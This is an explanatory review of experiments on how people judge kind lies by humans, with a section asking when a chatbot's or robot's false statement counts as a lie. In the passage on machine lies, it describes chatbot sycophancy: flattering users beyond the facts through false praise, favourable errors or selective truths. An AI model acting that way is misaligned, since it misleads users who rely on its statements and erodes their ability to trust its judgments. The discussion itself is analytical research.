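# How people judge prosocial lies told by humans and by machines

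## What prosocial lies are and how judgments of them are measured

A prosocial lie is a false statement intended to mislead someone for that person's own benefit. Psychologists and behavioural economists have run many experiments on how people judge humans who tell such lies. A smaller, newer group of studies examines how people judge robots or chatbots that tell them.

Suppose someone writes a poem and shows it to a friend. The friend thinks it is poor but sees how much the writer hopes for praise, and calls it wonderful. This is a prosocial lie. The writer then pastes the same poem into a chatbot, which also calls it wonderful. Whether the chatbot has told a prosocial lie is harder to settle, and depends on what a lie is.

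### Lies, prosocial lies and white lies

Much of the research on how people judge kind lies uses definitions from *Are liars ethical?* (2014), by the psychologists Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer. They define a lie as a false statement that someone makes to mislead another person. A lie is prosocial if the speaker also means to benefit the person who hears it, and altruistic if it also leaves the speaker worse off. The friend's praise of the poem is prosocial, and it would also be altruistic if the friend then had to sit through a public reading because of it.

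A white lie, in the same scheme, is a lie about something trivial, and it may benefit either the liar or the person lied to. A friend who falsely claims to have read the poem, to avoid embarrassment, tells a white lie that is not prosocial. A doctor who tells a dying patient that the outlook is good may be telling a prosocial lie, but it is not a white lie because the subject is not trivial. Levine and Schweitzer cite a survey in which over 55% of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts warranted, and over 10% told patients outright lies.

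Researchers use "white lie" in different ways, which makes the literature confusing. *I Like the Food You Made!* (Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues, 2022) uses the term only for prosocial lies with low stakes. Economists often use it for any lie that benefits the other person, whatever the stakes.

Most people see false praise as a lie, even when it is conventional politeness. Cantarero and colleagues showed 455 people in the United States a photograph of a stranger's failed dish and asked them to rate two possible comments on a scale from 1 (not a lie) to 7 (a lie). "The dish looks nice" scored 5.40 on average, and "The dish does not look nice" scored 2.31. But the researchers also cite earlier work in which people regarded a helpful lie as less of a lie than a selfish one.

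The usual estimate that people lie in about a fifth of their social interactions comes from diaries. In *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), 77 college students reported about two lies a day, and 70 members of the local community reported about one, or one in every five interactions. Participants told more self-centred lies than lies for someone else's sake, except in conversations between women, where the two were equally common. This does not support the statement in *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) that most everyday lies are prosocial. The samples were also small, as Serota et al. (2010) point out, and some people lied far more than others. The community members averaged 0.97 lies a day, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Prosocial lies are a normal part of conversation, but their exact share is uncertain.

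### Who gains and who loses

Economists sort lies by their consequences. The standard scheme, from Erat and Gneezy (2012) and restated in *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2017), grew out of the sender-receiver game. In this game, an experimenter tells one player, the sender, a fact such as the result of a die roll. The sender reports a result, true or false, to a second player, the receiver, who then guesses the real one. The players receive one pair of payments if the guess is correct and another if it is wrong, and only the sender knows the amounts. By changing the amounts, the experimenter changes how much each player gains or loses from a successful lie.

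Two of the examples below come from an experiment in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues, 2015). Economists call a change "Pareto" if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off.

| Type of lie | Truth pays (liar / listener) | Lie pays (liar / listener) | Source of the amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic white lie: listener gains, liar loses | $0.10 / $0.10 | $0.09 / $0.30 | Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues |
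| Pareto white lie: both gain | $0.10 / $0.10 | $0.15 / $0.15 | Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues |
| Selfish black lie: liar gains, listener loses | $1.75 / $1.00 | $2.00 / $0.00 | Levine and Schweitzer |
| Spiteful black lie: both lose | $0.10 / $0.10 | $0.05 / $0.05 | Invented illustration |

The example in the spiteful row is invented because researchers rarely study spiteful lies. None of the 8,728 observations that Capraro pooled involved one.

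Both kinds of white lie in the table can be prosocial. A lie that helps the listener and neither helps nor harms the liar can be prosocial too. In *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021) call this an "altruistic neutral" lie. The friend's praise probably belongs in the Pareto row, since it spares the writer some hurt and the friend an awkward conversation. Levine and Schweitzer call this kind of lie mutually beneficial and give the example of a husband whose wife asks whether she looks fat in a dress.

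The distinction strongly affects whether people lie. In the experiment by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, 83% of participants told the Pareto lie but only 23% told the altruistic one, although the altruistic lie cost them one cent and gave the other player twenty.

Payments alone do not show what a sender is trying to do. In Erat and Gneezy's Pareto game, both players earned $20 after a correct guess and $30 after a wrong one, yet 35% of senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying as such, even when everyone gains from it. Vanberg (2015), in *Who never tells a lie?*, objects that the instructions gave senders little reason to expect the receiver to believe them. A sender who expected disbelief could have told the truth to produce the wrong guess. Vanberg ran two new experiments in which senders had better reason to expect belief, and found no sign of a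 pure aversion to lying. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the second player's guess and letting the sender's report alone fix the payments. Senders then need not worry about being believed, but the false report also no longer leads anyone to do anything, so it is arguably less of a lie.

The two definitions of kind lies also differ in that Erat and Gneezy classify lies by who gains and who loses, while Levine and Schweitzer classify them by what the speaker intended. The two usually agree in a game with fixed payments, but they can disagree in the poem example. If the friend's lie encourages the writer to send the poem to a magazine and the reply is humiliating, the lie has done harm but was still prosocial by Levine and Schweitzer's definition. The intention-based definition is more useful for studying judgments because observers often have to judge a liar before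 anyone knows the outcome.

### Warmth, integrity and moral character

Someone who learns what the friend really thought of the poem can conclude both that the friend cares about the writer and that the friend is willing to say false things. Researchers measure these two judgments separately. Perceived warmth, which many of the studies call benevolence, is how kind and well-meaning people judge someone to be. Perceived integrity is how far people judge someone to hold to principles such as telling the truth. Work on trust usually also includes ability, meaning skill or competence, but Levine and Schweitzer leave it out. Ability is harder to leave out with a chatbot, because a user who finds out that the praise was false may conclude that the system cannot judge poems.

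In the first study of the 2014 paper, participants learned what a sender had done in a money game and then rated the sender on seven-point scales. Levine and Schweitzer measured warmth with two statements, "This person is kind" and "This person has good intentions". They measured honesty with "This person is honest" and "This person tells the truth". Their third study used longer scales, with words such as "empathic" and "caring" for warmth and "deceptive" (scored in reverse) for honesty. These honesty items are narrower than integrity as a whole, which also includes keeping promises and treating people fairly.

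Participants judged the sender's overall moral character in a separate measure. They rated whether the sender was ethical, moral and a good person, and whether the sender's decision was ethical and moral, so the score mixes a judgment of the person with a judgment of the act.

It is less clear how separate the three scores are in practice. In the first study, moral character correlated at 0.77 with warmth (1 would be a perfect match) but only 0.24 with honesty, and a statistical test for items that move together put morality and warmth in one group and honesty in another. Part of this gap comes from the design, in which every liar was generous and every truth-teller selfish. The second study also included selfish liars and generous truth-tellers, and the correlation between honesty and moral character rose to 0.72. Moral character was still more closely linked to warmth than to honesty in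 all three studies. When people in this type of experiment rate a liar as "more moral", they probably largely mean "kinder". The separate scores are also more informative than the moral character score, because a kind lie can raise warmth while lowering honesty. In the first study, people rated altruistic liars as kinder but less honest than selfish truth-tellers.

### Two kinds of trust

Levine and Schweitzer adopt a definition of trust as willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things of another person. They distinguish two kinds of trust by what one expects. Benevolence-based trust rests on the expectation that the other person will act kindly. The writer shows it by lending the friend money without a written agreement. Integrity-based trust is willingness to rely on someone's word without checking it. The writer shows it by sending the poem to a magazine based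 only on the friend's opinion.

Levine and Schweitzer measured benevolence-based trust with the trust game, in which a participant starts with $1 and can keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passes it, it grows to $3, and the partner can either keep everything or return $1.50. People might also pass the dollar because they like risk or equal shares, so Levine and Schweitzer asked participants how far they trusted the partner to return money. In the first study, these answers correlated closely with the participants' choices, at 0.89. To measure integrity-based trust, they invented the Rely-or-Verify game, in which a participant either accepts a partner's statement as true or checks it.

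Prosocial lies raised the first kind of trust and lowered the second. Levine explains the second effect for general readers in *Chicago Booth Review*: people who know that someone lied to them, even kindly, will be less likely to believe what that person says.

The distinction between integrity-based and benevolence-based trust matters for machines because much of what a chatbot gives people is statements. Someone who asks it about a poem, a rash or a contract needs integrity-based trust most. Benevolence-based trust also matters, for instance when a user confides something painful, but a chatbot that people found kind but didn't believe would be of limited use.

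### When a machine's false statement is a lie

Levine and Schweitzer's definition requires an intention to mislead, and it is not obvious that a machine can have one. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on deception by social robots, holds that robots cannot deceive in the human sense, though people can program them to behave in ways that mislead. On that view, the intention belongs to the designer. The paper also describes an alternative from the robotics scholar Sætra, who defines deception by its effect on the person deceived, regardless of what the robot intended.

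If only the designer's intention counted, it would be hard to classify false praise of the poem that emerged from training without anyone planning it. If only the effect counted, every mistake that a user believed would be a deception. A workable test that draws on both counts a machine's statement as a lie if it is false, if the system has information that shows it to be false, and if the system produces it because of the belief it will create in the listener, whether that results from a designer's rule, an operator's instruction or training. The machine need not be conscious or have wishes, but applying the test requires knowledge of how the system arrived at its answer, which users seldom have. An experimenter can supply that knowledge by writing a story in which a robot tells a patient something that contradicts its sensors.

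People may not see a machine's false statement as a lie. Esposito and colleagues report earlier research in which people thought a robot's deceptive actions in a game were deliberate but its false statements were unintentional. Researchers studying reactions to lying machines therefore have to check that participants believed the machine was lying.

An error is a false statement made without intent to mislead. If the chatbot calls the poem a sonnet because it miscounted the lines, it has made an error. If it mistakenly judges the poem to be good, its praise is also an error, even if the praise is pleasant to read.

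Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency, across many answers, to agree with, affirm or flatter its users more than the facts warrant. Researchers could test for it by showing a chatbot the same poem many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and comparing the answers. A sycophantic system may tell lies in the sense above, but it may also make sincere errors that favor the user, or select only flattering truths. Sycophancy is not always prosocial, because praise that keeps a poet subscribing without improving the poem benefits the company more than the poet.

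Unlike a prosocial lie, a tactful truth softens the delivery but leaves the listener with an accurate belief. A friend who tells a poem's writer, "The image in the third verse is striking, and the rhymes need work," is being kind, truthful and useful. If the friend mentions only the striking image, hoping the writer will take the whole poem to be good, the writer is deceived even though every word is true. Esposito and colleagues describe a classification that separates lying from concealment, which omits the truth, and equivocation, which hides it in vague wording.

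### What the evidence has to answer

The definitions alone leave open three questions about the friend and the chatbot. The first is whether a kind lie improves or harms people's opinion of the liar, and the effect may differ for warmth, integrity and each of the two kinds of trust. The second is whether it matters that the liar is a machine. People might forgive a chatbot because it has nothing to gain, or blame it more because they expected accuracy from it, not tenderness. The third is whether observers who approve of a kind lie would want to be told such lies themselves. A person can think well of the friend who praised the poem and still want to be told if their own poem is bad.

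## Money-game experiments: how people judge and trust a person who lies to help

Money games make it easier to test whether a kind lie improves people's opinion of the liar. An extra dollar clearly benefits the listener, and an experimenter can turn a generous lie into a selfish one by changing the payments. Much of the evidence comes from games that Levine and Schweitzer ran for two papers, one in 2014 on moral judgment and one in 2015 on trust.

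### The deception game

Levine and Schweitzer's 2014 experiments use a version of the sender-receiver game called the Number Game. The sender learns which number from 1 to 5 a computer has supposedly drawn (it is always 4) and reports a number to the receiver, a stranger. The receiver, who has no other information, usually picks the reported number. If the receiver picks 4, the sender earns $2 and the receiver earns nothing. If the receiver picks any other number, the sender earns $1.75 and the receiver earns $1. Truthfully reporting a 4 therefore probably leaves the receiver with nothing, while lying by reporting a 3 probably costs the sender 25 cents and earns the receiver $1.

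In the first study, 196 people from a city in the northeastern United States read about one sender's choice, including all the payments, and rated the sender from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Altruistic liar | Selfish truth-teller |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | 5.03 | 4.30 |
| Warmth | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Honesty | 3.50 | 5.06 |

Participants rated the liar about a point and a half lower on honesty than the selfish stranger, almost as much higher on warmth, and higher on moral character. But the liar was also generous, so participants may simply have preferred a generous stranger to a selfish one. They might have liked the generous stranger even more without the lie.

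Levine and Schweitzer addressed this problem in their second study, with 211 participants. For half of the senders they reversed the payments, so that the truth gave the receiver a dollar and cost the sender 25 cents, and a lie took the dollar away. This added an altruistic truth-teller and a selfish liar to the original pair.

| Sender | Warmth | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic truth-teller | 5.64 | 5.85 |
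| Altruistic liar | 4.97 | 3.91 |
| Selfish truth-teller | 4.21 | 5.18 |
| Selfish liar | 2.91 | 2.42 |

The altruistic liar still scored higher than the selfish truth-teller on warmth and moral character, although the gap in moral character had narrowed (4.80 against 4.31) and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The altruistic truth-teller seemed kinder than either. Averaged over both motives, lying lowered ratings of moral character from 4.98 to 3.97 and of warmth from 4.92 to 3.91. A selfish motive lowered moral character ratings more, from 5.21 to 3.71. Participants rated only the selfish liars as immoral, meaning significantly below the midpoint of the scale.

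The ratings also affected one another. Participants rated altruistic liars as more honest than selfish liars, though both had told the same kind of lie about the same number. They also rated truth-tellers as kinder than liars with the same motive. Apparently people form a general impression of someone, and it influences their answers to specific questions, so a warmth score partly reflects how honest the person seemed.

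The same study separated what senders intended from what happened. Senders knew that the computer would sometimes deliver the opposite of the message they chose, so an altruistic liar could accidentally send the truth and leave the receiver with nothing. Such accidents made no detectable difference to the ratings. If the same holds for the friend who praised the poem, the writer's opinion of the friend should depend little on whether the praise helped, provided the writer knows what the friend was trying to do.

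### Lies that help nobody

In the third study, 269 online participants judged senders who could tell one of four lies. Telling the truth always paid the sender $2 and the receiver nothing. Lying gave the receiver either $1 or nothing, and cost the sender either 25 cents or nothing.

When the lie changed nobody's payment, participants rated liars' moral character 3.58 and truth-tellers' 4.52. This is the clearest sign in the 2014 paper that people dislike lying itself, since the liar gained nothing and hurt nobody. Participants also rated liars lower than truth-tellers, 3.68 to 4.75, when the lie cost the sender money without helping the receiver.

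When the lie helped the receiver, the order reversed, with liars averaging 4.88 and truth-tellers 3.90. It made no difference whether the lie had cost the liar money. This is slightly surprising, because a sacrifice ought to be better evidence of kindness than a free favor. But the sacrifice was only 25 cents, and people might react differently to a larger one.

Truth-tellers' scores also depended on which lie they had turned down. A sender who told the truth scored 4.52 when lying was pointless, but 3.93 when an altruistic lie was available, although the truth and the payment were the same. Participants seem to have seen the second sender as refusing to help. Part of kind liars' advantage in these games therefore comes from participants marking down the truth-tellers they are compared with.

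### Lending money to a liar

Ratings cost participants nothing. In the 2015 paper, Levine and Schweitzer had participants risk money on the liar in the trust game.

In Study 1a, 121 online participants were themselves the receivers. A coin had landed on heads, and the partner's message reported either heads or tails. The payments were the same as in the Number Game. Most participants (89%) followed the message. The experimenters then revealed the coin flip, the payments and what the partner had known. Among participants whose partner had told an altruistic lie, 56% passed their dollar in the trust game, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told a selfish truth. Participants still rated the liars as more deceptive, at 5.37 out of 7 compared with 2.88 for the truth-tellers.

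These participants had gained from the lie and may have been returning a favor. So in Study 1b, 257 people played the trust game with a sender who had lied, or told the truth, to someone else. Fewer people passed the money overall, perhaps because the participants were mostly students and played for $2 instead of $1. But the gap was similar, with 39% trusting the altruistic liar and 21% trusting the truth-teller.

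Another possibility is that participants wanted to compensate liars for the 25 cents they had given up. Study 2, with 293 participants, used lies that cost the liar nothing. When the lie left the sender's pay unchanged, 69% trusted the liar and 37% the truth-teller. When the lie also earned the sender an extra 25 cents, the figures were 59% and 36%. The difference between the two types of lie was not statistically significant. The second type is closer to everyday flattery, which usually benefits the speaker too.

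All of these experiments still compare a helpful lie with an unhelpful truth. Levine and Schweitzer addressed this in Study 3a (312 participants) and Study 3b (974 participants) by reversing the payments for half the senders, as they had done in 2014. Study 3b also had control groups that learned the payments but not the sender's choice.

| What the participant knew about the sender | Study 3a: passed the money | Study 3b: passed the money |
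|---|---|---|
| Told an altruistic truth | 47% | 66% |
| Told an altruistic lie | 48% | 71% |
| Payments only | no such group | 47% |
| Told a selfish truth | 26% | 28% |
| Told a selfish lie | 24% | 22% |

Trust depended heavily on the sender's motive and hardly at all on whether the sender had lied. In Study 3b, with liars and truth-tellers pooled, 69% of participants trusted an altruistic sender, 47% trusted a sender they knew nothing about, and 25% trusted a selfish one. Both gaps are 22 percentage points, which suggests that about half of the liar's advantage in the earlier studies came from the trust liars gained by being generous, and the other half from the trust truth-tellers lost by being selfish.

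The altruistic liar's five-point lead over the altruistic truth-teller in Study 3b was not significant, and the two were practically tied on warmth (5.25 and 5.15) and stated trust (4.68 and 4.71). In Study 3a, by contrast, lying lowered warmth from 4.36 to 3.89 and stated trust from 3.46 to 3.05, averaged over both motives, although it did not change how many people passed the money. Because participants could only pass or keep the money, their choices may not reveal a small loss of trust. With about 80 people in each group, Study 3a could easily have missed a drop of 10 points. Study 3b was about three times as large, and a rough calculation from its figures rules out a penalty for altruistic lying of more than about five points.

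Levine and Schweitzer also used a statistical analysis to examine why the sender's motive affected trust in Study 3a. Differences in perceived warmth accounted for the effect, but differences in perceived deceptiveness did not. They conclude that selfishness harms this kind of trust and deception does not. The experiment supports this conclusion for the decision to pass money, but the conclusion is too strong for trust in general because stated trust dropped in the same study.

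Lying made selfish senders look worse. In Study 3b, selfish liars scored 2.54 for warmth, compared with 3.39 for selfish truth-tellers, although both had kept the same amount of money from the receiver. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that people regard honesty as the default, so someone who lies to make money seems more deliberately unkind.

### Do lies make people seem warmer?

In Chicago Booth's *A ‘Good’ Lie Can Increase Trust*, an interview for general readers, Levine says that prosocial lies "can actually increase trust". This is true when the truth would leave the other person worse off. But lying did not significantly increase warmth in any of the three experiments that allow a comparison with an equally helpful truth, and it reduced warmth in two of them. People respond warmly to generosity, and they mostly still recognize it in a lie.

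The original comparison is still useful because sometimes the only alternative to a kind lie is an unkind truth. If a friend thinks a poem is poor and can only call it "wonderful" or "poor", the first studies suggest that calling it wonderful will make the friend look kinder. In conversation there are nearly always other options, such as praising one image and suggesting work on the rhymes, but a game with fixed messages rules these out.

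The fairer comparison is also flawed, because the two senders differ in more than whether they lied. An altruistic truth-teller in these games has turned down a chance to lie for money, while an altruistic liar has turned down a chance to gain by being honest. People may give the truth-teller credit for resisting the temptation to lie, and that may account for some of the truth-teller's higher warmth ratings in the 2014 study.

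### Taking a liar's word

A participant can pass money in the trust game without believing anything the partner says, so Levine and Schweitzer used their Rely-or-Verify game to test whether people would believe a kind liar. The participant reports whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even. The partner knows the answer and sends a message, which may be false. The participant can rely on the message or pay 50 cents to learn the answer. A correct report earns the participant $1.50, so someone who verifies always ends up with $1. The partner earns most when the participant relies on a false message.

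| Partner's message | Participant relies (partner / participant) | Participant verifies (partner / participant) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $0.75 / $1.50 | $0.50 / $1.00 |
| Inaccurate | $1.50 / $0.00 | $0.00 / $1.00 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If partners always told the truth, participants would always rely, and partners could then earn more by lying. If partners always lied, participants would always verify, and partners would do better to tell the truth. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behavior, so each side must mix its choices in proportions that leave the other indifferent between its options.

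Let *p* be the probability that the message is accurate. A participant who relies on the message earns 1.50*p* dollars on average, and one who verifies it gets $1 for certain. These are equal when *p* = 2/3. Let *q* be the probability that the participant relies on the message. An accurate message earns the partner 0.75*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*), or 0.50 + 0.25*q*, dollars on average, and an inaccurate one earns 1.50*q*. These are equal when *q* = 2/5. If both players are rational and indifferent to risk, partners tell the truth two-thirds of the time and participants rely on the message 40% of the time.

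The main text of the 2015 paper wrongly gives the probability of an accurate message as 1/3, which is the probability of an inaccurate one. Appendix B gives the correct figure, 2/3. The error does not affect the results, because Levine and Schweitzer use only the 40% reliance rate as a benchmark.

In a pilot with participants who knew nothing about their partner, 31% relied on the message. The pilot also gives some reason to doubt that the game measures only integrity-based trust. The decision to rely on the message correlated almost as strongly with the partner's perceived warmth (0.48) as with their perceived integrity (0.52).

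In Study 4, the main experiment, 457 online participants learned how a sender had behaved in four earlier rounds of the coin game with four different people. One type of sender had lied every time, and each lie raised the other person's pay from 25 cents to a dollar. The sender lost money on two of the lies and gained money on the other two. The other type had told the truth every time, including two rounds where a lie would have paid both players more. Participants then played one of the two trust games with this sender.

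| Game | Sender with four prosocial lies | Sender with four truths |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: passed the money | 57% | 40% |
| Rely-or-Verify: relied on the message | 37% | 57% |

The same history made people more willing to lend the liar money and less willing to believe the liar's message. Both differences were statistically significant, and participants' stated trust followed the same pattern. In the trust game, they rated their trust in the liar at 4.11 on the seven-point scale and their trust in the truth-teller at 3.54. In Rely-or-Verify, the ratings were 3.57 for the liar and 4.46 for the truth-teller.

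This lack of belief is surprising because a false message in Rely-or-Verify can only hurt the participant, so a partner who cared about the participant would have a good reason to tell the truth. Someone who had spent four rounds lying for other people's benefit should therefore be fairly safe to believe, but most participants still paid to check. They seem to have taken the earlier lies as evidence that the sender would lie again, without giving much weight to why the sender had lied.

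It is less clear that kind lies reduce this trust below what a stranger would get. The share of participants who relied on the liar, 37%, was not significantly different from either the 40% benchmark or the 31% in the pilot. The share who relied on the truth-teller, 57%, was well above both. These figures suggest that a record of honesty makes a person more credible than a stranger, while a record of kind lies makes little difference. But the pilot took place in a laboratory and Study 4 was online, so the comparison is loose. A group of online participants who knew nothing about the sender would have settled the question.

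In the Chicago Booth interview, Levine extends this finding to selfish lies, but Study 4 had no selfish liars. It would be surprising if people believed selfish liars more than kind ones, but the experiment doesn't show how much less they would believe them. Study 4 also had no sender who was both honest and generous, so it can't show what the liar lost by not finding a kind way to tell the truth.

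The warmth ratings in Study 4 are also odd, because they differed between the games even though participants had read the same history. In the trust game, participants rated the liar as warmer than the truth-teller (4.72 against 4.16), but in Rely-or-Verify the difference was not significant (4.30 against 4.46). Participants gave these ratings after playing, and Levine and Schweitzer suggest that a game about accurate information made honesty itself look kind. If that is right, the friend's praise will seem less kind to a writer who wanted an opinion to act on than to one who wanted encouragement.

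### Are kind liars really more generous?

People who lend money to an altruistic liar are betting that someone who was generous once will be generous again. The trust experiments measured people's willingness to make that bet, but not whether the liars were generous again. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues come closer to testing this. Their 1,212 participants first chose whether to tell a white lie, which was altruistic for some and Pareto for others, and then each played one of two further games.

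In the dictator game, a participant has 20 cents and decides how much to give to a stranger who has nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two participants each have 10 cents and decide whether to transfer it to the other, who receives double. The pair earns the most if both transfer, but each participant earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does. Participants gave away 22% of their money on average in the dictator game, and 35% of participants transferred theirs in the prisoner's dilemma.

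Altruistic liars gave about 1.1 cents more than truth-tellers in the dictator game, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). Adjusting for sex, age and education raised it to about 1.3 cents (p = 0.03). The result was much stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, where altruistic liars had more than three times the odds of cooperating that truth-tellers had.

The result was the opposite for Pareto lies, which benefited both players. Truth-tellers gave about 1.4 cents more than liars, and their odds of cooperating were twice as high. The difference in giving was only marginally significant after the same adjustments (p = 0.06), but the difference in cooperation remained. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2013) in which people who told Pareto lies gave less in the dictator game.

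A likely reason is that generous and selfish people both have cause to tell a lie that pays everyone, so telling it is weak evidence about them. Refusing it costs money, and the people who refuse may be those who follow moral rules in general. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues similarly suggest that some participants tell the truth, share and cooperate because they think it right, whatever the payments. They admit that they cannot sort individuals into such types, because each participant made only one choice about lying. Since 83% of participants told the Pareto lie, the results for those who refused it come from only about 100 people, split between two games.

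The observers in the 2015 trust experiments may therefore be right about altruistic liars and wrong about liars who also profit. In Study 2, 59% of them trusted a sender whose lie had benefited both players, while 36% trusted a truth-teller. But telling the truth in that study left the receiver with nothing, while in the Pareto game of Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues it gave both players 10 cents. A truth-teller who leaves a stranger with nothing may well be less generous than one who passes up an extra five cents for each player. The friend's false praise is closer to a Pareto lie, so it is probably not strong evidence that the friend is generous.

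### Replications and conflicting results

Participants trusted the kind liar more than the unhelpful truth-teller in all six of the 2015 paper's experiments, which included about 2,400 people in total. But the same two researchers ran all six, using similar games and materials, so the repeated result is weaker evidence than a successful replication by another team would be.

There is little public record of independent attempts to repeat this work. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* introduces a database, run by an open-science group, that pairs over 4,400 original findings with attempts to repeat them. FORRT's *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, the database's page for the journal that published the 2015 trust paper, lists 16 studies but not that paper. The database may have missed a replication. The page does list a failed replication of a related study, Wiltermuth's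 2011 finding that people cheat more when they split the proceeds with someone else. That study was about how people behave, not how others judge them, so it is only indirect evidence about judgments of liars.

The database does cover Erat and Gneezy's study, the experiment behind much of this work. FORRT's *White Lies* lists one replication, by Vanberg, and classes the outcome as mixed. In the replication, 32 of 106 senders (30%) told the truth when a lie would have paid both players more, nearly the same behavior as in the original. But in a questionnaire afterwards, most of these truth-tellers said they had not expected the receiver to follow their message, which fits Vanberg's objection to the original study.

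Observers of a truthful sender might suspect the same kind of double bluff. To guard against this, Levine and Schweitzer stated in the instructions that senders knew most receivers followed the message. In Study 3a, they also replaced the coin with a number draw, so that a receiver who distrusted the message could not tell which other number to pick. The results closely resembled those of Study 3b, which used a coin, so double bluffs probably do not explain the main finding.

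Findings conflict on whether men or women are more likely to tell altruistic white lies. Erat and Gneezy found that women were, but Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues found that 26% of men and 18% of women told them.

Evidence suggests that lies also damage trust in people other than the liar. In *Do Lies Erode Trust?*, Gawn and Innes (2018) had participants play a deception game and then a trust game with different players. Those who had been lied to were less trusting and less trustworthy afterwards, even after the researchers allowed for effects on earnings, mood and beliefs about how honest people in the experiment were. This is consistent with the 2015 results, because deception games of this type usually tempt the sender to profit at the receiver's expense, and Levine and Schweitzer measured trust in the person who had lied. But measuring only trust in the liar would miss any damage to trust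 in others, and it would be useful to know whether kind lies cause such damage too.

### What small games leave out

Participants in these experiments knew far more than people usually know about a liar. They saw the true number, the message, both sets of payments and what the sender had known. A writer who discovers that a friend's praise was false has to guess why the friend lied, and may decide that the friend was lazy or wanted to be liked. Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge this problem and cite work by Wang and Murnighan (2013) in which people saw some well-meant lies, such as a lie to a medical patient, as unkind and trusted the liar less. The games show how people respond to a kind motive once they are sure of it, but not how often they assume that a real liar meant well.

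The lies were also about facts, such as how a coin landed, that mattered to the receiver only because money depended on them. A lie that earned the receiver a dollar therefore took nothing of value away. People who ask about a poem or a diagnosis usually want to know the truth, and a false answer deprives them of it even if it comforts them. The games probably make kind lies look better than they would in those cases, and they leave out lies whose benefit is uncertain.

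Other features of the design could have the opposite effect. Levine and Schweitzer point out that many prosocial lies protect feelings rather than earnings, and that people may find these more innocent. They also suggest that a lie that spares someone a loss could seem kinder than one that brings a gain. The altruistic liars usually gave up only 25 cents, and it is hard to say whether larger stakes would make people more grateful to a kind liar or more worried about relying on one.

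Most of the experiments show a single lie between strangers. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) makes this criticism of research on morally motivated lies in general, including the 2015 trust paper. Study 4 partly addresses it with a history of four choices, but participants read about all four at once and had no relationship with the sender to protect. Levine and Schweitzer themselves expect that kind lies may lose some of their value as a sign of kindness over time, while the liar becomes less credible. For example, if a friend calls every poem wonderful, the praise will eventually stop pleasing the writer much, even when it is true.

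## Scenario and choice studies: when people approve of a kind lie, and when they want the truth

In scenario studies, participants read a short story and judge the people in it. These studies can cover cases that the money games leave out, where the truth itself matters to the listener. A researcher can change how useful the truth is by changing one line. For example, a poet might have a week left to revise a poem in one version, while in another the poem is already in print.

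### When the truth does unnecessary harm

For *Community standards of deception* (2022), Levine asked people when they thought lying was right, looked for a pattern in their answers and tested it in a series of experiments. She found that most people accept a lie when the truth would cause "unnecessary harm". Whether the harm is unnecessary depends on how much the truth would hurt at the time and how much it would later help the person learn or change something. If a truth hurts but is useful, most people think one should tell it. According to Chicago Booth's account of the research, the wish to spare someone's feelings is not enough on its own to justify a lie.

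Jensen, Levine and colleagues report an experiment in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* in which participants judged, as outside observers, whether lying or telling the truth was more ethical.

| Share who thought lying was more ethical | Truth has little later value | Truth has later value |
|---|---|---|
| Truth hurts at the time | 66.7% | 10.9% |
| Truth hurts little | 19.0% | 6.0% |

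Most people preferred a lie only when the truth would hurt and serve no purpose, and even then a third preferred the truth.

Suppose a speaker shows a colleague the slides for her talk and asks what he thinks, and he finds them cluttered. If she asks the evening before, the criticism will sting but she can still fix the slides, so the harm is necessary and he should tell her. Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how to lie* reports that most people take this view when a colleague asks about an outfit the day before a presentation. If she asks two minutes before she goes on stage, she can't fix anything and the criticism may unsettle her, so under Levine's rule he may say that the slides look fine. After the talk, the truth is useful only if she will give it again. If she has another audience next month, he could praise the slides on the day and raise the problem a week later.

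Jensen and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an employee about to give a presentation asks a colleague about an ill-fitting suit. When the employee had no other suit to change into, and the truth was therefore clearly useless, only a small majority of participants (55%) thought the colleague should lie. When the employee could change, 78% thought the colleague should tell the truth.

Levine identified eight circumstances in which most people accept a lie. The listener may be emotionally fragile, near death or likely to find the truth confusing. The lie may help someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. Or the subject of the lie may be trivial, a matter of opinion or something the listener cannot control. Most of these circumstances make the truth either more painful or less useful. Trivial matters fit this pattern less well, because the truth about them usually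 hurts little, and only 19% of observers preferred a lie when the truth was neither painful nor useful.

In one of Levine's stories, a manager has a list of employees to lay off within the month, and an employee on the list drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie. When the story added that the employee was getting married the next day, the figure rose to 52%. The lie would only delay the bad news until after the honeymoon, but someone about to lose a job might want to spend less on the trip. That may be one reason why almost half of the participants still objected.

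Levine also compared people who imagined telling the lie, people who imagined hearing it and people who judged it as outsiders. In all three groups, a majority approved of lying when the truth would hurt considerably and be of little use later. One participant wrote that if a careless driver killed her dog, she would want her family to say it had died peacefully in its sleep. Another wanted friends to be honest about her appearance while she was at home, but not once she was out at a bar. Levine's dissertation, *Navigating the Tension Between Benevolence and Honesty*, presents this approval as a challenge to philosophers who assume that people would rarely consent to deception.

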